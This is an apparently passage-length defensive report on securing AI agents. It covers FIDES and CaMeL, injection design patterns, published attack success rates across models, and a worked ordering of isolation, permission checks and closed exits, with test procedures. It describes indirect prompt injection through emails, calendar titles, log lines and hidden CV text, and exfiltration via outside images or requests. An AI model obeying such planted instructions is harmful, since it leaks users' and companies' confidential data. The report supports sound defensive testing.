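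The labels can also block an email when nobody is attacking. The combined schedule is readable only by people who may read every entry. If the manager may not read one of the entries, for example because it concerns a takeover they don't know about, the rule on readers stops the email until the employee removes that meeting or explicitly allows the disclosure.

Some requests can't have a fixed plan. When the employee asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and create an event if it finds one, the next step depends on untrusted text. FIDES can limit the second model's reply to "yes" or "no" and show only that to the planner. A hostile email might cause the wrong answer, but one word can't carry instructions to forward her mailbox. A separate query then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

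### Tasks lost to the protection

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover four settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack). They paired each task with the planted instructions for the same setting, using the benchmark's strongest attack on that model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The averages weight the four settings equally.

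| Set-up | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Full protection reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points. Policies alone would have stopped the attacks, but an ordinary agent with policies loses permission to act almost as soon as it reads an email. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered about 8 of the lost points. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same policies, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Since o1 dates from 2024, a current model would probably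 fail fewer tasks because of confusion about variables.

A better model won't complete all the tasks that fail under FIDES, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. FIDES refuses, as its policy intends, because the file is untrusted. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices has to extract the amount and account number as data, check them against its own supplier records, and ask a person to approve anything unusual.

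The zeros in the table need qualification. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on FIDES with policies, which the researchers reclassified after reading the records. In some such cases the benchmark had scored an action that the policy blocked, and in others the attack changed only text or sent a Slack message that the policy allowed. More importantly, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack in the test. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, and a developer who treats calendar titles as the company's own data would leave the agent open to attacks through them.

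FIDES also tracks only direct movements of data, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about the data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing all such inferences would mean forbidding almost every outside action after the agent had read anything secret.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests a different weakness. Its attacks falsify data instead of giving orders, for instance by imitating the separators between records so that a model reads a value from the wrong place. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports these success rates on AgentDojo:

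| Version of CaMeL | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Two models, no policies | 25.0% |
| Labels and policies on direct data flows | 23.1% |
| Strict version, which also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

For this test, the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. With the normal policies, CaMeL did barely better than separating the two models alone. In the strict version, a value also becomes untrusted if untrusted text decided which part of the program produced it. The researchers add that writing complete policies is much harder for a real company than for a benchmark.

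CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. Its planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so it has to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tests CaMeL on teams of agents, found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted the output format, which had to be added to get reasonable results. This is a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools, but a company that connects new tools every week would have to keep doing it.

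### Six published patterns

Most companies won't build a system as general as CaMeL or FIDES, and many of their agents do narrower tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six simpler designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service bot could send a link to the last order this way, but it couldn't discuss what the order contained.
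- Plan-then-execute fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. Planted text can alter what goes into a call but can't add one.
- Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model without tools, which returns something limited, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can misdescribe itself but can't affect how the agent reads the others.
- The dual LLM pattern keeps untrusted values in variables that the planning model can move around but not read.
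- Code-then-execute has the model write a complete program first, as CaMeL does.
- Context minimisation removes text once the agent no longer needs it. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, can turn a customer's message into a database search and delete the message before writing the quote, so a demand for a discount hidden in the message has no effect on the price.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends plan-then-execute, the dual LLM pattern or code-then-execute for an assistant that handles email and calendars. The choice depends mainly on how much the later steps need to vary. A nightly job that collects invoices can use map-reduce with very little loss of functionality, but an assistant that answers open-ended questions about a mailbox needs more flexibility.

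Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want these designs used alongside ordinary precautions, with every agent running in a restricted environment and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions.

### How current models fare

Models have become much harder to hijack since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests, but published attack success rates still depend heavily on who chose the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the developer's extra safeguards were on.

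The effect of repeated attempts is clearest for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates of up to 92%.

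If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after 100 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 0.99$$

The measured rate was far lower, so some scenarios seem to resist almost any number of attempts, while others fail after only a few. A company can't predict its own risk by scaling up a single-attempt rate, nor can it treat that rate as the risk from a persistent attacker.

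The success rate of attacks depends just as much on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

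Later Claude models improved on this. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, and about 31% of the time in a web browser without safeguards. Professional testers ran the browser attacks in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, apparently the same set. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

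Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model, tested without Anthropic's production safeguards, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it also notes that in some cases the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the rules. When the instructions were planted in emails, web pages, files or tool results, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate for planted instructions was about 75 times its rate for direct attacks, so a company should ask which kind of attack a rate describes.

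PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, compares 22 models on the same tests. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and added attacks based on those its researchers had found in real products. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. All models ran at medium effort, with k=5, which normally means five runs of each test case.

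| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the best and worst models is very large, and so is the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

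PromptArmor's attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost nine times OpenAI's. For Opus 5, PromptArmor reported 10.0%, Gray Swan reported 2.0% after 15 attempts, and no attacks succeeded in Anthropic's browser test. The testers used different tasks and attacks, so the figures don't contradict one another. Their incentives also differ, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models and PromptArmor sells protection to companies that use them. PromptArmor also advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than those of other benchmarks.

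A fairer comparison would test every model against the same adaptive attacker and change one condition at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a similar method, based on a study of 14 models. A company choosing a model would learn more from a small test of this kind, using its own tools and documents, than from comparing developers' published rates.

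### Whether a low success rate is enough

People who favour relying on the model point to these recent gains. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and "very hard to prompt inject successfully". On this view, a strong model with a classifier and some monitoring already stops nearly every attack that an ordinary company will face. It can also follow an open-ended request without a developer having to anticipate each step. With full protection from FIDES, GPT-4o completed 50% of ordinary tasks instead of 84%, and a company would have that lower completion rate whether or not anybody attacked it.

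Developers also combine several layers of defence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists hardened instructions, spotlighting and a classifier called Prompt Shields among Microsoft's defences, alongside FIDES. Each layer can catch attacks that another misses, as the safeguards on Opus 4.8 did in coding. The benefit is smaller if one text can fool several layers at once, as Nasr and colleagues found with combined detectors.

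Advocates of enforced limits argue that a success rate doesn't give enough assurance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect improvements in models and detectors to remain "heuristic in nature", so a general-purpose agent that relies on them can't offer reliable guarantees. Costa and colleagues say that businesses, banks and hospitals need rules whose outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgement. They also doubt that human approval is an adequate substitute, because attackers can mislead people, who also tire of confirmation requests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

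This objection is stronger when an attacker can target many companies. PYMNTS reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, and describes this rate as a meaningful risk. If an attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 companies and every company's assistant reads it, a 1% rate means about ten successful attacks. The attacker can then try again with different wording.

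The two camps disagree less about the measurements than about how much harm a single failure would do. If an assistant summarises public news and can't send anything out, an attack success rate of 1% or 2% is probably acceptable, and a system like CaMeL would be excessive. If an agent reads outsiders' email, can open customer files and can write to any address, one successful attack could expose thousands of records. The case for enforced limits is stronger for such an agent, even with the best current model.

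Enforced limits also keep working when the model changes. If a company switched from Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3.1 Pro to save money, the attack success rate on PromptArmor's tests would rise from 2.4% to 50%, and nothing in the agent's ordinary work would reveal the increase. A rule that the mail tool accepts only recipients named by the user would work the same way with either model.

But such a rule doesn't prevent false summaries like those in the log attacks. To prevent those, either the model must resist the hidden instructions or a person must check the source.

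## Putting the controls in order: a worked deployment

Few companies can put every control in place at once, so they have to choose an order. They could separate tenants first, then check permissions, then deal with hostile text, or they could start with hostile text. The better choice depends on who shares the system and what the agent can do.

### The case for starting with isolation

Separate caches and permission checks are settings or ordinary code, so they work the same way whatever the model reads or writes. Once every route to the data goes through the permission check, engineers have no more work to do on it until the system changes. These controls usually add little overhead, although separate prefix caches can noticeably slow long conversations on large models.

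Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions is never finished, because attackers reword their text, new models behave differently from old ones, and every new connector adds fields that outsiders can write in. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not the kind of problem "you “solve” and move on".

Missing isolation and missing permission checks also leak data without an attacker, whereas a planted instruction does harm only if someone writes it and an agent reads it. The number of leaks from these missing controls therefore grows with ordinary use. Suppose a supplier has 200 customers, each with 50 users who ask ten questions a day, for a total of 100,000 questions. If one in a thousand brings back another customer's text, the supplier has 100 leaks a day.

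Permission checks also reduce the damage from planted instructions, because a hijacked assistant can then reach only what its user may read. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) matches 11 risks with 13 countermeasures and lists access limits as a defence against both retrieval leaks and indirect prompt injection. Resistance to planted instructions doesn't prevent retrieval leaks, because a model that ignored every such instruction would still pass on another customer's file if the search put it in the prompt.

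### The case for starting with exits

A company whose assistant serves only its own staff has no other customers on its system. Its model provider may have thousands of customers, but the provider sets the boundary between them, and the company can do little except choose its account structure and test that boundary. Separating caches inside the company keeps colleagues from seeing one another's data, which is usually less urgent than keeping data from outsiders.

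Attack reports also support this order. Researchers have used planted text to steal data from several widely used assistants, and somebody used an issue title to attack Cline's release process. The cache attacks come from laboratories, and the audit of live services found no victims. Cache probes are harder to notice, though, so the number of reports probably exaggerates the difference in risk.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, quotes a similar argument from Michael Bargury of Zenity, who says companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity sells security for agents, but a company can follow this advice without buying anything. It can remove a web tool, stop the browser from loading images from addresses the model wrote, or make a log agent read-only. Each is a setting or a piece of code that works even when the model obeys an attacker.

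Only part of the third control is permanent work. Making the model resist hostile text is never finished, but blocking a route by which data could leave can be as quick and dependable as salting a cache, so the two jobs belong at different points in the order.

### A supplier with 200 customers

Suppose a supplier sells an assistant to 200 manufacturers. The customers share one model server, one document index and one semantic cache. The assistant reads each customer's files, mail and calendars. The supplier's engineers investigate faults with a second agent that reads logs from all 200 customers.

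In the table, "closes" means the leak cannot happen if the control works as designed, "limits" means less data leaks or the leak lasts for a shorter time, and "leaves" means the control makes no difference.

| Scenario | Separate caches and indexes | Permission check on every read | Closed exits and restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival times a shared prefix cache to confirm a guess | Closes between customers | Leaves | Leaves |
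| A shared semantic cache returns another customer's answer | Closes between customers | Leaves, unless the check covers cached answers | Leaves |
| Another customer's chunk ranks first in a search | Closes | Closes | Leaves |
| A user asks about a file after losing access to it | Leaves | Limits to the delay before the change takes effect | Leaves |
| A stranger's calendar title carries instructions | Limits to one customer's data | Limits to what the user may read | Closes theft if no exit remains; leaves false answers |
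| A log line carries instructions for the engineers' agent | Leaves, if customers' logs stay together | Limits, if the agent may read only the logs for the current fault | Closes commands and outgoing data; leaves false summaries |

Isolation and permission checks deal with the first four scenarios, apart from the delay after access is withdrawn.

Two controls prevent the third scenario, and the supplier should have both because they can fail separately. If a programmer forgets the filter on one route, a shared index leaks other customers' records, but a separate index that opens only with the customer's own credential prevents this. Indexing a file under the wrong customer can defeat both controls, because the file gets the wrong label in a shared index or goes into the wrong customer's separate index.

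The log scenario is the most dangerous for this supplier. Any customer's users may be able to add text to the logs, and the engineers' agent reads that text while it has access to information about all 200 customers. Separating customers inside the product doesn't help, because the agent works across the whole system. The supplier can fix much of this with a few settings, so it shouldn't wait for the first two controls to be finished.

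A sensible order for the supplier is:

1. Turn off the shared semantic cache, make the engineers' agent read-only and block its outside connections.
2. Give each customer a separate index and a secret cache salt, both chosen by the server from the user's credential.
3. Check the user's permissions on every search, direct fetch and tool call.
4. Close the customer assistant's exits before connecting it to mail or calendars.
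5. Add marking, classifiers and better models, and keep testing them.

Turning off the semantic cache comes first because the cache can accidentally return a complete answer to the wrong person, and turning it off only slows responses and uses more computing time. The supplier can turn it on again once each customer has a separate cache, divided further where staff have different permissions. The timing probe requires a deliberate attacker and mostly confirms guesses, so on its own it would rank lower. But adding the salt takes little work once the server identifies the customer, so there is no good reason to delay it.

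The steps are listed in the order they should be done, and the fourth must be finished before launch. If the supplier completed the first three and then connected outsiders' mail to an assistant with open exits, one hostile message could still expose everything the reader is allowed to see. A supplier whose assistant is already live can disconnect mail, or block outside images and links, while its engineers build the rest.

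Some assistants have to write to outsiders, so the supplier can't block every way for data to leave. Fixing the recipients in advance limits the theft in the fifth scenario but doesn't rule it out, because a permitted recipient may be the attacker.

### One company's internal assistant

Now suppose one of the manufacturers builds its own assistant for its staff, using a model service under its own account. The same six scenarios look different:

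| Scenario inside one company | Separate caches and indexes | Permission check on every read | Closed exits and restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague tests a guess about another employee's prompt | Closes, if each user has a separate cache | Leaves | Leaves |
| A clerk receives a cached answer written for a director | Closes, if each user has a separate cache | Leaves, unless the check covers cached answers | Leaves |
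| Another department's chunk ranks first | Limits, if each department has an index | Closes | Leaves |
| A user asks about a file after losing access to it | Leaves | Limits to the delay | Leaves |
| A stranger's calendar title carries instructions | Leaves | Limits to what the user may read | Closes theft if no exit remains; leaves false answers |
| A log line carries instructions | Leaves | Limits, if the agent may read only the relevant logs | Closes commands and outgoing data; leaves false summaries |

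Isolation now takes more resources, because the company has to separate individual users to stop colleagues from probing one another. It also achieves less, because the attacker is an employee who has signed in under their own name. Only the last two scenarios let an outsider take data from the company.

The order therefore becomes:

1. Close the exits, restrict the log agent's tools and turn off the semantic cache.
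2. Check permissions on every read.
3. Add marking, classifiers and better models, and keep testing them.
4. Separate prefix caches for the departments with the most sensitive prompts, such as legal and personnel.

The one exception is an assistant with no permission check. The company shouldn't let it search restricted files while engineers work on the exits, because a single question about salaries could cause a leak. It can start with documents that every employee may read, such as the staff handbook, and add the rest once the check works. If a company buys an assistant with built-in permission checks, the second step is instead to find files shared too widely.

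Some single companies should follow the supplier's order. For example, an investment bank may advise both the buyer and the target in a takeover, with separate teams that must not learn each other's plans. Confirming a guess about the other team's memo could be valuable, so the teams need separate caches and indexes from the start.

### A test for isolation

idvorkin-ai-tools' *Vector & Embedding Weaknesses*, a page on a personal site, suggests storing a marked secret as one tenant and searching for it as another. With 200 customers there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs, but the supplier can cover them with 200 questions if it designs the markers well.

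The tester adds a marker document to each customer's store. Every marker has the same sentence, such as "The harbour code for this customer is", followed by a different invented word. A test account for each customer then asks, "What is the harbour code?" All 200 markers match this question about equally well. If the search has no tenant filter and returns ten chunks, at least nine of them will probably be other customers' markers. If the filter works except for one mislabelled document, the search returns two markers instead of one. The tester has to inspect the retrieved chunks as well as the answer, because the model might pick the right code from a list it should never have received.

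Each customer must also get its own marker back, because otherwise a broken search that returned nothing would pass the test. If that marker is missing, the system may be filtering after the search, with the other 199 markers filling the search results before being removed.

The identical question also tests the semantic cache. If customers share a cache, the second customer to ask may receive the first customer's code. The supplier should run the test once with the cache on and once with it off, to find out which component caused any leak.

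The supplier can test the prefix cache by sending the same long prompt twice from one test customer and then once from another, and checking the server's hit counter or the number of cached tokens in each response. The first customer's second request should hit the cache, and the other customer's request should miss. If the design deliberately shares a common opening across customers, the other customer's request should hit only for that opening.

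Suppliers may need customers' agreement before adding markers to live stores. Testing with invented customers avoids the need for agreement, but it won't reveal a mistake in one real customer's settings.

### A test for permission checks

This test uses a marker document that only one group may read, and two members of that group:

1. Both users ask a question that only the document answers, and both get the answer.
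2. An administrator removes one user from the group.
3. Both users repeat the question every minute.
4. The tester records when the removed user stops getting the answer, and confirms that the other user still gets it.

The company should set an acceptable delay beforehand. If the limit is 15 minutes and the answer disappears only after an overnight update, the system has failed, even though it eventually applied the rule.

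The removed user should ask in both the original conversation and a new one, because the original may still contain the document's text and an agent with memory may have saved a summary. The tester should also try the document's direct link and any tool that can open it. If the company uses nested groups, the tester should repeat the test by removing the user from an inner group, because a program that copies permissions may miss that change.

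Passing this test shows that the system follows the recorded permissions promptly. It can't show that the recorded permissions are right.

### A test for hostile text

The tester puts a harmless instruction in a file's title, in an invitation from an outside account and in a log entry. The instruction could be to include a particular nonsense word in the assistant's answer. An employee then asks ordinary questions about recent files, today's meetings and a fault. The conversation should continue for another turn or two, because the calendar attacks on Gemini sometimes took effect only after the user's next message.

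If the nonsense word appears, the model followed text it should have treated as data. Most models will do this occasionally, and the company should track how often. The more important test is whether the assistant can be made to send anything out. For this, the company uses a second harmless instruction to contact a server it controls, then checks the server's records for a request.

The model might ignore that instruction, which would leave the exit untested. Dehghantanha tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. An engineer can apply this assumption by sending a forbidden tool call straight to the software that runs the tools, as if the model had written it. The engineer can also send the display software an answer containing an outside image. Both programs should refuse every time. A company can accept an occasional nonsense word in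 an answer, but a single request to the test server means an exit is open.

Running many test attacks can give false confidence. If 300 attempts all fail, they are much weaker evidence of a low success rate when they are rewordings of three ideas than when they are independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of test attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should group attacks by method and count the groups.

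The company should repeat the first two tests when it changes the code, the cache settings or the way it copies permissions. It should repeat the test for hostile text when it changes the model or adds a connector.

### What official guidance recommends

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends document stores that check permissions, strict separation between groups of users, and permanent logs of what the system retrieved. It also recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. That is reasonable for a library of company policies, but an assistant that reads mail has to accept text from strangers. OWASP's example attack is a job applicant's CV with instructions in white text on a white background, and its remedy is software that detects hidden text. That software wouldn't catch malicious instructions in a calendar title, which can be in plain view.

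OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 4 August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs) third, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. The list ranks risks, so it doesn't give an order for the three controls. The risks also overlap, since another customer's chunk in an answer could count under both the second and ninth entries.

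OWASP's overall advice to developers is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This supports putting enforced limits ahead of classifiers. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions. Invicti reports that neither list is complete on its own, so a company with an agent needs both.

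Cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced. The document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends parts of all three controls:

- Operators should separate agents into segments, so that an attacker who takes over one can't easily move to others.
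- The system should check identity and permission at each request. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.
- A person should approve actions where mistakes are costly, including outgoing network connections. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, not the agent.

The agencies say controls on input can only "partially mitigate" common risks. They group their advice by stage, from design to operation, and don't rank the measures. They do recommend starting an agent on low-risk tasks and gradually giving it more access and independence.

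They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out both worked deployments, since one handles customers' confidential files and the other can reach personnel records. Many companies already use agents for such work and are unlikely to stop. For them, the advice is most useful as a reason to start with an assistant that has little read access and cannot send anything.

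David C gives the closest thing to an official ordering of the controls, though only for prompt injection. He starts with making developers aware of the problem, then moves to design, especially ordinary software that limits what the system can do. Next come techniques that make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, and then monitoring. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. Closed exits therefore also help with monitoring, since every blocked request can raise an alert.

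But monitoring creates another store of sensitive data to protect. David C suggests that companies may need to log the model's full input and output. The supplier's logs would then contain confidential text from 200 customers, along with any instructions attackers had planted in it. These logs need the same separation and permission checks as the original documents, and the engineers' agent should have only the tools it needs when reading them. The joint guidance adds that agents should have no write access to logs, so a hijacked agent can't erase the evidence.

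The agencies tell companies to align their controls with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on zero trust, which means not trusting a request merely because it comes from inside the network. OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. These references help a company fit the controls into an existing security programme, but they don't establish which to build first.

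### Incident records and attempts in 2026

For the 2026 list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

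OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count doesn't establish that, because few attacks, poor detection or companies keeping quiet would produce the same result. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in products and would miss a supplier that had left its own cache shared between tenants, so low counts are weak evidence against either order of controls.

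Scans of the public web show that people are planting instructions for AI agents in web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32% more malicious examples in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year, but three months is too short to establish a trend. Most of what the scans find is harmless. Google had to filter out large numbers of articles and research papers about prompt injection, and SecurityWeek reports that the genuine examples include pranks, search engine tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away.

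The security company Forcepoint ran similar searches. Neither it nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports injections on live web pages. None of these counts measures how often agents read or obeyed the text. Google scanned web pages, but not the private mail, invitations and logs that matter most in the two deployments.

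Criminals seem interested in those routes. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that people on closed forums are advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, and predicts attacks through calendar invitations in the coming months. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, but if such tools become common, attackers will need less skill, which strengthens the case for closing exits early.

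There is less evidence about defences in use. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that only 11 of 100 agents in commercial use withstood a single hostile document, with coding agents and agents that operate a computer the most exposed. The review, called AIRQ, tested how agents behaved, and the OWASP vote was about risks, so neither shows how many companies separate their caches, check permissions on every query or block the routes by which data can leave.

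The funding behind these figures also matters. Security companies, including F5 and WitnessAI, sponsor OWASP's AI project. Google, Forcepoint, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and published their own research. Tech Times calls the AIRQ review independent, which leaves unclear who paid for it. A company would learn more about its own position from the three tests, which need a few marker documents and some test accounts.
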